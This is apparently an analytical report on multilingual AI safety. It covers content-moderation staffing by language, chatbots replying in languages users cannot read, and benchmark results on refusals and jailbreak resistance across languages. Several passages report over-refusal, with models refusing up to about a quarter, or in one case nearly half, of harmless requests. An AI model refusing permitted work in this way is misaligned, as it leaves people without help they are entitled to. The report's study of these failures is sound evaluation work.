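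A blind spot like this can last because reviewers' decisions help train the classifiers. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) explains that reviewers label each violation with the rule it breaks, and that these labels improve the software. A post the software never selects gets no such label unless a user reports it. X's *DSA Transparency Report* also lists random samples of posts among its training data. These samples can reveal missed content, provided the person labelling them reads the language.

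User reports are the other way to reach a reviewer. Anyone who sees a public post can report it, but a private chat often has only one reader, who has to notice the problem. Even then, reporting it may not help. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported harmful ChatGPT replies and says OpenAI didn't respond to 19 out of 20 reports (*OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*), though this doesn't prove that nobody read them.

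### Choosing a reader

Meta sorts content by whether a reviewer needs to read it. Posts that require a particular EU language go to teams for that language, while about 4,600 "language agnostic" reviewers around the world judge material such as nudity. YouTube has a similar group, and INACH's *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA*, a brief from a network of organizations against online hate, notes that it also handles some items whose language YouTube cannot identify. A text in an unrecognized language can therefore go to a reviewer whose job normally requires no reading.

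Language identification errors can also send a text to the wrong team. Shahid and colleagues interviewed people whose tools for collecting social media posts often labelled romanized or mixed-language text as English because it was in Latin letters. Routing software with the same fault would send romanized Tamil to an English reader. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) found that Snapchat generally doesn't track the language of content.

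When a user asks in Thai and the model answers in English, the exchange could go to a reviewer for either language, and the same choice arises with classifiers. For human review, routing by the language of the question is probably safer, since a Thai reviewer is more likely to read English than an English reviewer is to read Thai. A reply that switches languages halfway may need more than one reviewer.

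### What a translation shows and hides

If nobody on the team reads the language, the reviewer can use machine translation. For languages that the software handles well, a translation shows what the reply is about and what it literally tells the user to do. This is often enough to recognize instructions for making a weapon, or a refusal to give them.

Coded words are harder, because a translation can be correct and still hide the meaning. During the Kenyan election of 2007–08, people spread hatred and violence using the Swahili word "madoadoa", which translates as the harmless-sounding "spots". One of Shahid and colleagues' interviewees said that by the 2022 election, people spreading hatred had switched to "sipangwi" ("I am not told what to do"), the title of a popular song. A reviewer would need to know current politics as well as the language to recognize such words.

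Dialects cause other translation errors. Kenyan researchers told Shahid and colleagues that Google Translate favors an outdated form of Sheng, a mixture of Swahili and English, over newer varieties, and Tanzanian researchers said that it favors Kenyan Sheng over standard Tanzanian Swahili. These are individual specialists' impressions rather than measured error rates, and translation software may have improved since. The problem may also be smaller for a model's replies than for users' messages, because models probably write in a more standard form of the language.

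Translation can also change how serious a text seems. *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* describes a survey in which people read Mandarin posts, either in the original or in English translation, and said whether the posts broke Facebook's rules. English-speaking reviewers judged the harmfulness of the translated posts differently from native speakers. If a translation loses the tone, a reviewer may mistake a threat for a joke, or the reverse.

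Finally, translation can hide a change of language. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered a distressed English message in Russian, the language of the reply was the sign that something had gone wrong. If a review tool had translated the whole conversation into English, the reviewer would have seen only an English reply to an English message. A tool that showed the original beside the translation and labelled the language of each sentence would keep the change visible.

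### Judging the text

Meta's reviewers may have a tool that highlights slurs and the names of dangerous organizations, depending on the region, and pop-up notes that explain certain words. These aids help with known terms, but not with a song title that has just become a code word.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how good the moderation decisions are in each language. Meta publishes the share of automatic removals that it later reversed. On Facebook in the first half of 2025, this ranged from 5.9% for Slovenian to 24.7% for Maltese. It was 6.3% for Irish, for which Meta had no reviewers, and 20.6% for Spanish, for which it had more than 3,000. A low rate can mean that the software made few mistakes, that few people complained, or that nobody recognized the mistakes. The rate also leaves out harmful posts that stayed online.

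### How many people read each language

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms and search engines to report their moderation staff for each applicable official language of the member states (DFRLab, *Learning more about platforms from the first Digital Services Act transparency disclosures*, 2023). The table gives some of the numbers INACH compiled from reports covering late 2024.

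| Language | Meta | TikTok | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 212 | 1,524 | 4,187 |
| German | 470 | 532 | 250 |
| Italian | 427 | 290 | 175 |
| Bulgarian | 55 | 38 | 22 |
| Estonian | 6 | 17 | 10 |
| Latvian | 4 | 22 | 11 |

The Meta column covers Facebook and Instagram and leaves out reviewers who handle English posts from outside the EU. In the first half of 2025, Meta had three reviewers for Latvian, three for Estonian and one for Maltese. Latvia had 1.1 million monthly Facebook users. Three reviewers who each work 40 hours a week can cover at most 120 of the week's 168 hours.

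*Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compared six companies' platforms, using reports from summer 2023 to autumn 2024. About 16 million EU users of X, 8 million of LinkedIn and 7 million of Snapchat lived in countries whose national language had no moderator on that platform. These users also write in other languages, and the languages without moderators accounted for an average of 31% of tweets in those countries.

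For X and YouTube, the researchers also estimated how much people post in each language and compared staffing with that of English. For Spanish, for example:

relative staffing = (Spanish moderators / Spanish posts) / (English moderators / English posts)

Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic averaged 55% on YouTube and 7.5% on X. X had about as many moderators for Italian as for Bulgarian, although Italian posts were 78 times as common. The X comparison is approximate because it combines moderator counts from 2023 and 2024 with posts from one day in September 2022.

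The pattern is the same in X's own figures, which cover April to September of an unstated year. English was the primary language of 1,117 of its 1,275 moderators, and Italian was the primary language of one. X hired specialists for the languages most common in the reports its moderators review. If moderators review few Italian reports because hardly any of them read Italian, this method could underestimate the need for Italian specialists.

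### The newest EU reports

Since July 2025, platforms have had to use a common format for these reports. Trujillo and colleagues checked the first ones, which cover the second half of 2025, for eight large platforms. The rules also require each platform to report how accurate its automated moderation is in all 24 official EU languages, but only Facebook and Instagram reported on all of them. X reported on seven languages, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country, and Pinterest gave no figures by language or country. Trujillo and colleagues give conflicting accounts of LinkedIn, first that it gave figures for 22 languages and later that it reported by country. YouTube listed 6,024 language-agnostic moderators without explaining what they do.

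Even complete staffing figures would not show the reviewers' workload in each language. The DSA doesn't require platforms to disclose the language of the posts they moderate, and none of eight large platforms did so between September 2023 and January 2024, according to AlgoSoc. The public can therefore see how many reviewers a platform has for Latvian without knowing how many Latvian posts they have to review.

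The latest reports, on the first half of 2026, show fewer moderators overall. Social Media Today reports that TikTok had 3,738 for the EU, down from the 6,354 it reported in October 2024, and made 94.1% of its removals without human review, and that Meta's number fell from about 7,700 in March to about 5,900. These totals don't show which languages lost moderators.

### How much hate could the staff review?

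*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) estimated what such staffing can achieve. Native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets posted on September 21, 2022. On average across eight languages, about 0.29% were hateful. No classifier could reliably separate these tweets from the rest, but the best one for each language gave about half of them scores in the top 3.2%.

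Ranking the tweets makes human review more practical. In a million tweets with the average share of hate, about 2,900 would be hateful. Reviewers who read the 32,000 highest-ranked tweets would find about 1,450 of them, or one in every 22 tweets they read. Without the ranking, they would find about one in every 345.

The researchers then simulated a system in which moderators review the highest-ranked tweets first. The ranking combined the hate score with the number of reactions in the first ten minutes, because posts that more people see do more harm. With the moderator numbers that Twitter, now X, reported, the system prevented an average of 24.5% of exposure to hate across the six languages with staffing figures. Exposure fell meaningfully in English, French and German, while Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese remained "effectively unmoderated". About 1,000 moderators would be enough for a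 large reduction in German, but Arabic would need at least ten times as many because of its volume of posts and weaker classifier.

The simulation deliberately assumes a slow, thorough review, so real teams might manage more. It also measures staff capacity rather than actual reviewing. Five months after the tweets appeared, only about 20% of the hateful ones were gone. The researchers found no clear difference between languages despite large differences in staffing, although the test could have missed any effect that wasn't large.

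### What AI companies disclose

These numbers show that a global company can have very few reviewers who read some widely spoken languages. We can't use them to estimate how many reviewers an AI company needs, because nobody outside the companies knows how often their classifiers flag replies in each language, and a reviewer may have to read a whole conversation instead of a single post. AI companies also have their own language models for translation, which may be better than the tools in the older studies.

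OpenAI has published more about the languages its software handles than about those its staff read. In its EU report for 2024, OpenAI states that a new moderation model improved on the old one in 98% of the languages tested. In Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and six other languages, it did better than the old model did in English. According to the same report, human agents review violations that can lead to account termination, and internal experts check the agents' work, but the report doesn't name the languages either group reads. OpenAI's 2026 account of its safety work mentions red teamers, who try to provoke harmful behavior, and specialists who help decide when to call the police, but it doesn't name any languages for these groups.

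Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models to businesses, lets authorized employees examine flagged prompts and replies. For European customers, Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring* specifies where these employees are located, but working in Europe doesn't establish which languages they can read.

EU law may soon require OpenAI to disclose more about its moderators' language skills. OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025* follows the general reporting rules of the Digital Services Act (DSA), not the article that requires reporting on staffing by language. But on August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine. According to the Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, such services must publish their first report on moderators' linguistic expertise within six months of designation, so OpenAI's is due by the end of February 2027.

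This report may not cover the staff who review ordinary chats. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the new duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, and that it is still unclear whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function. The required breakdown also covers only official EU languages, so OpenAI could fully comply without revealing whether anyone on its review team reads Thai, Tamil or Swahili.

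## What happens to users who cannot read the reply?

When no reviewer sees a reply, only the user can notice anything wrong in it, which is difficult if they can't read its language. Several small studies describe the problems that people with limited English have with chatbots and translation software. None measures injury or delay caused by a reply in the wrong language.

### What can go wrong

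Suppose a Thai-speaking father asks how much fever medicine to give a small child, and the reply is in English. He can't use the reply if he reads no English, and if he reads only some, he may understand the dose but miss the sentence about cold remedies that contain the same drug.

The table gives four ways in which such a reply could cause harm. They are plausible, but nobody has measured how often they happen.

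| Possible harm | User reads no English | User reads some English |
|---|---|---|
| Missing a warning or instruction | misses everything, but knows it | may miss one sentence without noticing |
| Acting on a half-understood answer | may guess from numbers and drug names | may overlook a word such as "unless" that changes the instruction |
| Being unable to check or report an error | can see that the language is wrong, but can't judge the content | may suspect an error, but struggle to explain it |
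| Relying on a second machine translation | has to trust it completely | can compare parts of it with the English |

Someone who reads a little English may therefore be more likely to do the wrong thing than someone who reads none. A reply that switches languages near the end poses a similar risk to both. If the father got the dose in Thai and the warning in English, he might think the Thai part was the whole answer.

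The harm is probably often small. The father can type "Reply in Thai", and recent models nearly always use a language that the prompt names. But he has to know that this works, and in an emergency he may not have time. Being able to read English doesn't fully protect users either, since one distressed person wrote in English and got a reply in Russian.

### Translating the reply again

Many people would paste an unreadable reply into translation software. In *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how 452 people in a public museum relied on imperfect translations. Some errors made the text awkward, and others changed its meaning. People who knew only one of the two languages often trusted the translations too much, because they had no good way to evaluate them and no alternative. Experiencing the effects of an error could make them more careful, but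 if the reply is about medicine, the first error may already do harm.

A second translation adds another chance of error. If the chatbot gets a warning right 95% of the time and the translation preserves it 95% of the time, the user gets a correct warning about 90% of the time, assuming the errors are independent.

Some people check a translation by translating it back into the original language. *Translation in the Hands of Many* (2025) notes that experts disagree about how sound this check is. The check is also little use to the father in the example, because translating the Thai version back would give him a second English text, which he can't read either.

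### An emergency text line in 55 languages

In 2025, a 911 center in central Ohio added machine translation to its emergency text line. Court, Downing and Elsner (2026), in *LLMs in the Real World*, describe the launch and their visits to the center. Downing, a social worker, leads a team that helps immigrant and refugee victims of crime, and wanted to know what to tell the team's clients.

The center had accepted texts in English since 2019, mainly for deaf people and people who can't safely speak. Staff prefer voice calls because they can hear background noise and distress. The city provides human interpreters for those calls, and they helped with about 4,000 of the center's 670,000 calls in 2024. The text line was meant to be an additional option, but a local news report presented it as a replacement for interpreters.

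Publicity for the new service promised that residents could text 911 in their native language. No press coverage listed the 55 languages, so the researchers had to ask the center for the list. The list left out some of the county's most common languages. Texts in non-Latin scripts worked only for AT&T customers.

In September 2025, Court and Downing tried the system with two of Downing's colleagues, a native speaker of Arabic and a native speaker of Nepali. Both had prepared phrases from real text messages, including typos, dialect, idioms and mixed languages, and both ran into problems:

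- **Arabic.** The system was designed only for Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety, which people rarely use in text messages. It had clear difficulty with dialect words and spellings.
- **Nepali.** The system recognized Nepali only in Devanagari script. Most Nepali speakers in the area belong to a Bhutanese-Nepali community whose members text almost exclusively in Latin letters. The tester wasn't sure how to use a Devanagari keyboard and couldn't find all the characters.

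The dispatcher saw both the original message and its English translation, but usually couldn't read the original. The sender wasn't told that a machine was translating. They saw neither the translation nor the language the software had detected, so they couldn't see if it had detected the wrong one.

The center's staff couldn't easily judge the quality either. The software company used Microsoft's Azure service to detect languages and translate messages, and hadn't given the center any evaluation data. No human translator checked the messages, during the exchange or afterwards. The company's representative said the goal was to shorten response times for people with limited English, but nobody was measuring whether it did.

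This is a case study with two testers. Court and colleagues don't say how many messages failed, and the service was too new for a statistical analysis. They document a serious risk, but no case in which anyone was harmed.

The system translates messages between a sender and a dispatcher, whereas a chatbot writes the answer itself. A chatbot user can see at once that a reply is in the wrong language, while the sender of a mistranslated text sees nothing unusual. But a dispatcher who gets a garbled message can ask what it means or send help anyway, and most chatbot conversations have no one who can do this.

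A chatbot that "supports Nepali" may not support the Nepali people actually type. Some tools mistake other languages in Latin letters for English, as described above. A chatbot that made the same mistake with Nepali could answer a Nepali speaker in English.

### When the chatbot misreads the user

Mixed and romanized writing caused problems in a health chatbot too. In *SIM-UT*, Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026) used more than 5,000 simulated conversation turns to test three WhatsApp chatbots in India, South Africa and Kenya. A language model played the users in place of real patients, and local experts checked that its behavior was realistic.

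The Indian chatbot decides whether people can safely join a breathing rehabilitation program. Its users mostly speak Hindi and often type it in Latin letters, mixed with English, even though the interface is in Devanagari. The researchers tested it on 43 scenarios whose answers physiotherapists had set in advance. When the chatbot ran on MedGemma, Google's medical model, it handled English conversations correctly. In Hindi and mixed Hindi–English, it consistently missed details that could decide whether the person was eligible, such as "sirf ek hafte se" ("only for a week"). A reply in perfect Hindi would not have helped these users, because the model had misread what they wrote.

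The software behind the Kenyan chatbot, a diabetes coach for women, could end a conversation when the user wrote "thanks" or "sawa", Swahili for "OK", even if a safety concern was still open. In one test, the chatbot raised a concern about high blood pressure after a birth, and the session ended when the user next replied politely. The developers then blocked the software from closing a session while a serious concern was unresolved.

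Users who can't read a reply well may still say "OK" to it, as people often do with things they haven't understood. In *Designing Beyond Language* (Huang, Saha and colleagues, 2025), someone who helps patients at medical appointments said that patients often nod along with the doctor and then leave saying they didn't understand.

### People with limited English

Huang and colleagues interviewed 14 such helpers, including caseworkers, interpreters and medical students, who support Spanish-speaking patients with limited English in the United States. Each hour-long interview covered six illustrated stories about patients and AI. The researchers did not interview patients or test a product, so the study shows what experienced helpers expect, not how patients behave.

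Most of the helpers had seen AI tools give wrong information or translations, and they worried that their clients could not check the output. One said that AI translation systems "really only work for bilingual people". This helper had seen students submit translations without knowing how to adapt the words to the context.

Switching the reply to Spanish would not help clients who read neither English nor Spanish. Other clients come from Guatemala and speak a Mayan language, but ask for Spanish because Spanish interpreters are easier to find. A language menu would record Spanish for them, although it isn't the language they understand best. One helper made a flyer with a code that people could scan to hear information in the Mayan language Q'anjob'al, then learned that many families didn't know how to scan it.

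In *Foreign Domestic Workers' Perspectives on an LLM-Based Emotional Support tool*, Teng (2026) interviewed seven migrant women who cared for older people in Singapore and observed them using a chatbot. Each woman took part in one session of 60 to 90 minutes. All had basic English. Three found it hard at first to write detailed prompts in English and were more comfortable in their native languages. Four said they could communicate well in limited English, often in short fragments.

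The chatbot could understand broken English, but its users may not have understood its replies. One participant had trouble with some of the English words. Another was impressed that after a few words from her "it can reply a long long thing that is correct". The study didn't test how much of the replies the women understood. The chatbot declined to give medical, legal or financial advice, so a misunderstanding was less likely to be dangerous than in the fever example.

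### A readable reply for the wrong country

A person in crisis needs a phone number that works where they are and is answered by someone who speaks their language. In *Between Help and Harm*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025) gave five models 2,044 messages, about 40% of which suggested a mental health crisis, and collected three replies to each. The replies commonly gave generic or US contact information, although the researchers ran the tests outside the United States. They don't report how often this happened. All the messages were in English, so the study can't show whether people who write in other languages get better or worse contacts.

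Guessing a user's country from their language often fails. A Spanish speaker in Chicago needs an American helpline, preferably with Spanish-speaking staff. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) tested what seven models do when a question doesn't name a country. They wrote 60 prompts about laws and public services, such as "unemployment insurance and its coverage", in both English and Chinese. They ran each prompt with three system prompts, and an annotator labelled the 2,520 replies by hand.

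When the system prompt required a single answer, 74.5% of the replies to English prompts were based on US rules, and 53.3% of those to Chinese prompts were based on China's. A Chinese speaker in Germany could therefore get a fluent answer about benefits that don't exist there. The prompts were bare phrases, and a real question may contain more clues about the country. When a single answer wasn't required, replies to English prompts were often general or compared several countries.

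Wang and Suresh changed the language of the question but not the language of the reply, so we don't know whether a model that slips into English also tends to apply American rules. If so, translating the reply would let users read it but wouldn't correct the rules.

### How much harm has anyone measured?

The studies above show that people struggle with English text, trust translations they can't check and may get information for the wrong country. They don't show how often a wrong-language reply leads to an injury, a wrong dose or a late call for help. Wang and Suresh note that they did not measure whether people relied on the answers or came to harm. *Cross-linguistic differences in responses to patient queries on osteonecrosis*, which compares English and Chinese chatbot answers about a hip disease, also did not measure patients' understanding, decisions or health.

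Medical research on chatbots has mostly used English. In the systematic review *Current applications and challenges in large language models for patient care*, 88 of 89 studies evaluated models in English. Only two used Arabic, and only two used Mandarin.

Users who cannot read a reply could plausibly be harmed, but the evidence is indirect. Huang and colleagues cite earlier research in which patients with limited English were more likely to be misdiagnosed and to have complications with medication. That research covers care given by people, so it can't be used to estimate how often a chatbot's choice of language causes such problems.

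### Safeguards in the interface

A chatbot could show the language it has detected beside each reply, using the name its speakers use. For the text line, Court and colleagues recommend that both sides see the translation and confirm the language. They note that the sender is more likely to know enough English to spot an error than the dispatcher is to know the sender's language.

A button next to the label could then produce the same answer in another language, which the interface menus described in the first section don't do. The button could add an explicit instruction such as "Answer in Thai", so the user wouldn't have to know that such instructions work. It should also accept the language's name in any script the user types.

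If the detected language of a reply doesn't match the user's, showing a warning is probably better than hiding the reply. Detectors make mistakes, and some people want an English answer. *Translation in the Hands of Many* cites a 2010 study in which users felt uncomfortable when software hid translations that might be flawed, and preferred warnings and guidance.

The chatbot's greeting may also affect which language people write in. In *Beyond Bilingual* (2026), a study which 42 multilingual people completed, the chatbot opened every conversation in English. The researchers think this probably made people write more English, but they didn't test other greetings. If they are right, an English greeting could lead people to write in their weaker language, and the chatbot would then reply in that language. Offering a choice of languages at the start would avoid this.

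For emergencies, a developer could prepare a short message in each language and have human translators check it in advance. The software would show the message in both the user's language and English, in case it detects the wrong language or a neighbor or paramedic needs to read the message. Because the text is fixed, the model couldn't switch its language. The software would still have to recognize the emergency and find the right phone number. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues recommend up-to-date databases of local helplines with their opening hours, and Wang and Suresh advise asking for the user's location if it is missing.

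More text can also slow people down. Court and colleagues accept this as a reasonable concern about notices on an emergency line and call for tests. Their minimum requirements for AI interpreting, adapted from guidance by the SAFE-AI Task Force, include the right to refuse AI, a quick way to switch to a human interpreter and an easy way to report errors. A button labelled "I can't read this" in the user's language would make reporting errors easier than an English form would. None of these studies tests whether such measures prevent harm.

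### When the law requires a language people understand

More than 25 million people in the United States have limited English. *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557* (Youdelman and de Kervor, 2025) explains two laws that protect them in health care. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits organizations that receive federal money from discriminating by national origin, which can include a person's language. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act also covers federal health programs and health insurance marketplaces. Together, the two laws apply to nearly all hospitals, clinics and insurers.

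As of July 2026, eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, the government's online text of the rule, requires these organizations to take reasonable steps to give people with limited English "meaningful access". Language help must be free, accurate and timely. A qualified human translator must review machine translations when the text is critical to someone's rights or access to care, or when accuracy is essential. Becker's Hospital Review's *What the New U.S. Civil Rights Language Access Report Means for Healthcare* gives hospitals similar advice, including a second check of translated patient materials.

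A hospital whose chatbot answers Spanish-speaking patients in English could therefore breach the rule if it offers them no other help. But someone at home who asks ChatGPT about a symptom probably has no such protection, because answering health questions doesn't make a general chatbot a health program.

It is also unclear how the review requirement applies to a chatbot that writes directly in Spanish, since a translator would have no original text to compare with the reply. If such replies count as machine translation, a translator would have to review each one, so a hospital could hardly use a live chatbot for critical information.

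Enforcement is also limited. Under Title VI, people can sue only over intentional discrimination, while government agencies handle unintentional discrimination. A model's unintended switch to English would normally count as unintentional.

Court and colleagues point out that emergency services have a legal duty to provide language access. In Ohio, this duty did not ensure that anyone tested the text line in the Arabic and Nepali that residents use. The state had detailed requirements for its own use of AI, but the city had no equivalent policy.

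## Is a reply in the user's own language as safe as one in English?

Requiring a model to always answer in the user's language would prevent unreadable replies, but it wouldn't ensure safe ones. The small Llama 3.1 8B already answers in the user's language almost always across 12 European languages. Yet *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) found that the model gave harmful answers to about 35% of harmful requests in Latvian, compared with less than 1% in English.

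Tests like this change the language of the request, and the language of the reply changes with it. They show that a model can be less safe when people write in Latvian, but not whether it would be safer if it answered the same Latvian requests in English.

### A small average gap with large exceptions

*AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) tested 14 models with harmful requests in English, Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese. A refusal scored 1, a partial or evasive answer 0.5 and full compliance 0. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.00 both in English and across all four languages combined. Moderation software blocked every request before it reached either model, so these scores don't show how the models themselves would respond. The study didn't measure how many harmless requests the same software would block.

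The other 12 models scored 0.03 lower on average in the four languages together than in English. A quarter of the four-language set is itself English, so the gap between English and the other three languages is a third larger:

gap to the other three languages = 4/3 × gap to all four

The average gap is therefore about 0.04. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest gap, scoring 0.65 in English and 0.53 overall, implying an average of 0.49 in the other three languages. Two DeepSeek models and GPT-4o were slightly safer outside English. Spanish, Japanese and Portuguese all have plenty of training text, so these results are weak evidence about languages with less, such as Latvian or Telugu.

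Government AI safety institutes and partner bodies tested a wider range of languages in an exercise led by Singapore. In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) tested two older open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. Human annotators judged whether each reply was relevant and avoided enabling harm. On average, 85.1% of one model's replies and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable, but the report doesn't identify which model is which. In every language, the share of acceptable replies was within about 10 to 15 percentage points of the share in English.

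English wasn't always the safest language. On requests that threatened someone's privacy, both models gave acceptable replies less often in English than in their best other language, by about 8 percentage points for one model and 14 for the other. Outside English, both models were weakest against attempts to trick them into breaking their rules. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable replies to only about half of these prompts. Most results come from a single run with few annotators per language, so small differences between languages are unreliable.

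The annotators also found that most refusals gave a reason or suggested a legal alternative, though this information was worse in Farsi than in English. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models avoided a blunt no, which would be impolite. In Cantonese, they sometimes listed harmless alternatives without saying that they wouldn't help. Software that counts refusals by looking for phrases such as "I can't" would miss these replies.

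Some replies could not usefully be classed as safe or harmful. One reply to a Telugu question about a man in Yokohama switched to English and described where the actress Reese Witherspoon was born. Mixed-language replies appeared in every tested language except English and French.

### AI judges and human annotators

Most safety tests use a language model to judge the replies, since few teams can hire annotators in ten languages. Vij and colleagues compared such a judge with the human annotators. This is how often the two disagreed in the languages with the most disagreement:

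| Language | Judge and annotators disagreed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |

The judge and the annotators disagreed on 5% of replies or fewer in the other four languages, including English. The most common cause of disagreement was a reply that began with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway. In one example, someone asks whether they can run a DNA test on another person's hair. The reply mentions legal concerns but also explains what the test requires. The judge accepted it because of the warning, but the annotators rejected it.

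The disagreement in Japanese is larger than the gap in safety between English and any other language in the same exercise, so an AI judge could create a false gap or hide a real one. Human labels are imperfect too, since annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. The other safety scores in this section all come from AI judges, so large differences in those scores are more reliable than differences of a few points.

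### Too few refusals in one model, too many in another

A model can also fail by refusing harmless requests, which researchers call over-refusal. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, translated existing English tests into 11 languages and ran them on two small open models. The models failed in opposite ways:

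- **Llama 3.1 8B** refused 97.5% of unsafe requests in English, 80.6% in Bengali and 69.5% in Turkish. The drop was statistically significant in nine of the 11 languages.
- **Qwen 2.5 7B** refused unsafe requests about as often in most languages as in English. But it refused 6.4% of safe requests in English and between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages.

A single score that combined safe and unsafe requests could hide both problems. In every language, at least 94.6% of the replies were in the language of the prompt. Requiring Llama to reply in Turkish would therefore have changed few of its replies to Turkish prompts, and wouldn't have addressed the missing refusals.

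Prompts written to get around a model's safety training gave a different result. Both models refused far more of these in Bengali than in English, and the replies that complied were less harmful outside English. Al Sahili and colleagues suspect that the models followed these long prompts less well. A model can thus look safer in a language because it is less capable there, and this advantage may disappear as the model improves.

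Testing whether a model recognizes local harms takes more than translated requests. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) turns 200 harmful English requests into general and localized versions in up to 60 languages. The localized versions refer to groups, events or institutions that people in the region would know. Each request also has closely matching harmless versions. The table shows results for six of the models tested, in percent.

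| Model | Harmful replies, original English | Harmful replies, translated | Harmful replies, localized | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 31.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 7.7 |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 11.9 | 4.6 |

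If tested only in English, Olmo would have ranked among the safest of these models and Llama as the least safe, but Olmo did worse than Llama across the other languages. In most models, localized requests led to fewer harmful replies than general ones, but they also exposed different weaknesses. When a localized request and a general one were otherwise worded the same and only one led to a harmful reply, it was the localized one about 45% of the time.

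The over-refusal figures are less certain. Native or fluent speakers who checked a sample for Neuwinger and colleagues agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. If that holds for the whole set, people would object to about 35% of the requests labelled harmless. gpt-oss-20b refused only 32% of those requests, so in theory all of these refusals could have been reasonable. On a second set, however, it refused 45%, so by the same estimate at least 10% of the requests would be real over-refusals.

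### When an unreadable refusal counts as a success

The gpt-oss-20b model also looks very safe in Krasnodębska and colleagues' test, where it gave harmful replies to fewer than 2% of harmful requests in each of the 12 languages. But it almost always refused with the same English sentence, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." Only 1% of its replies to German requests were in German. Czech had the highest share of same-language replies outside English, at 24%.

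The usual measure ignores this:

attack success rate = harmful replies / harmful requests

On this test, an English refusal counts as a success because it contains nothing harmful, even if the user can't read it. A meaningless reply would too. An unreadable refusal does little damage when someone asks for help committing fraud. But the test also includes requests about suicide and self-harm, where the person needs to understand the reply.

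Krasnodębska and colleagues therefore measured language consistency alongside attack success. They started with versions of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B whose refusals other developers had disabled, and trained them to refuse again. For each language, they used 2,889 training pairs and 1,400 test requests. Each pair contained two replies to one harmful request, with the refusal marked as the better reply. The table shows percentages averaged over all 12 languages.

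| Languages in the training | 8B: harmful replies | 8B: replies in the user's language | 70B: harmful replies | 70B: replies in the user's language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 59.4 | 91 | 67.9 | 100 |
| All 12 | 3.5 | 69 | 0.5 | 99 |
| Six with the most text | 3.2 | 81 | 2.9 | 100 |
| English only | 2.5 | 68 | 5.1 | 100 |
| All except English | 2.1 | 70 | 2.0 | 100 |

Every kind of training made both models much safer, but the smaller one also answered in the wrong language far more often afterwards. According to the study, training on all 12 languages made attacks succeed least often in both models, but its figures show this only for the larger one.

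After training on English alone, the small model even looks safer than the large one. In Slovenian, it gave harmful replies to 2.1% of requests, compared with 19.8% for the large model. But only 43.7% of the small model's replies were in Slovenian, while all of the large model's were. The share of replies that were both harmless and in Slovenian has a lower limit:

harmless and in Slovenian ≥ harmless + in Slovenian − 100%

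At least 41.6% (97.9 + 43.7 − 100) and at most 43.7% of the small model's replies were both harmless and readable to a Slovenian speaker. For the large model, the share was at least 80.2%. The small model is more than nine times as safe by the usual measure, but the large one gave almost twice as many harmless replies that a Slovenian speaker could read.

### Does enforcing the user's language make a model less safe?

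Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that explicitly enforcing the user's language can make smaller models such as Llama 3.1 8B less safe. They report no experiment in which such a rule was the only change. The best support comes from versions of the small model that they trained on one language each. Here is how three of them handled Slovak requests:

| Training language | Replies in Slovak | Harmful replies |
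|---|---|---|
| French | 7.6% | 1.9% |
| Italian | 78.6% | 25.3% |
| Lithuanian | 5.1% | 12.3% |

The French and Italian versions fit the conclusion. One explanation is that the model learned to refuse mainly in certain languages, and keeping it in Slovak stops it from answering in them. But the Lithuanian version rarely answered in Slovak and was still much less safe than the French one, so answering in another language isn't enough to make a reply safe. These versions also had different training data, which could have affected their safety in other ways. The conclusion is plausible for small models, and the 70B results show that a larger model can be both safe and consistent.

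Measurements inside small models also suggest that refusals don't carry over well. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, compared hidden states for harmful and safe prompts in English, Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. In each language, they subtracted the average hidden state for safe prompts from the average for harmful ones. The result is a direction that separates harmful from safe, E for English and T for the other language. They then calculated how much of the English direction reappears:

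share retained = (E · T) / (E · E)

For example, if E were (4, 0) and T were (0.4, 3), the share would be 1.6/16, or 10%. The model would clearly separate harmful from safe prompts in the other language, but mostly along a different direction than in English.

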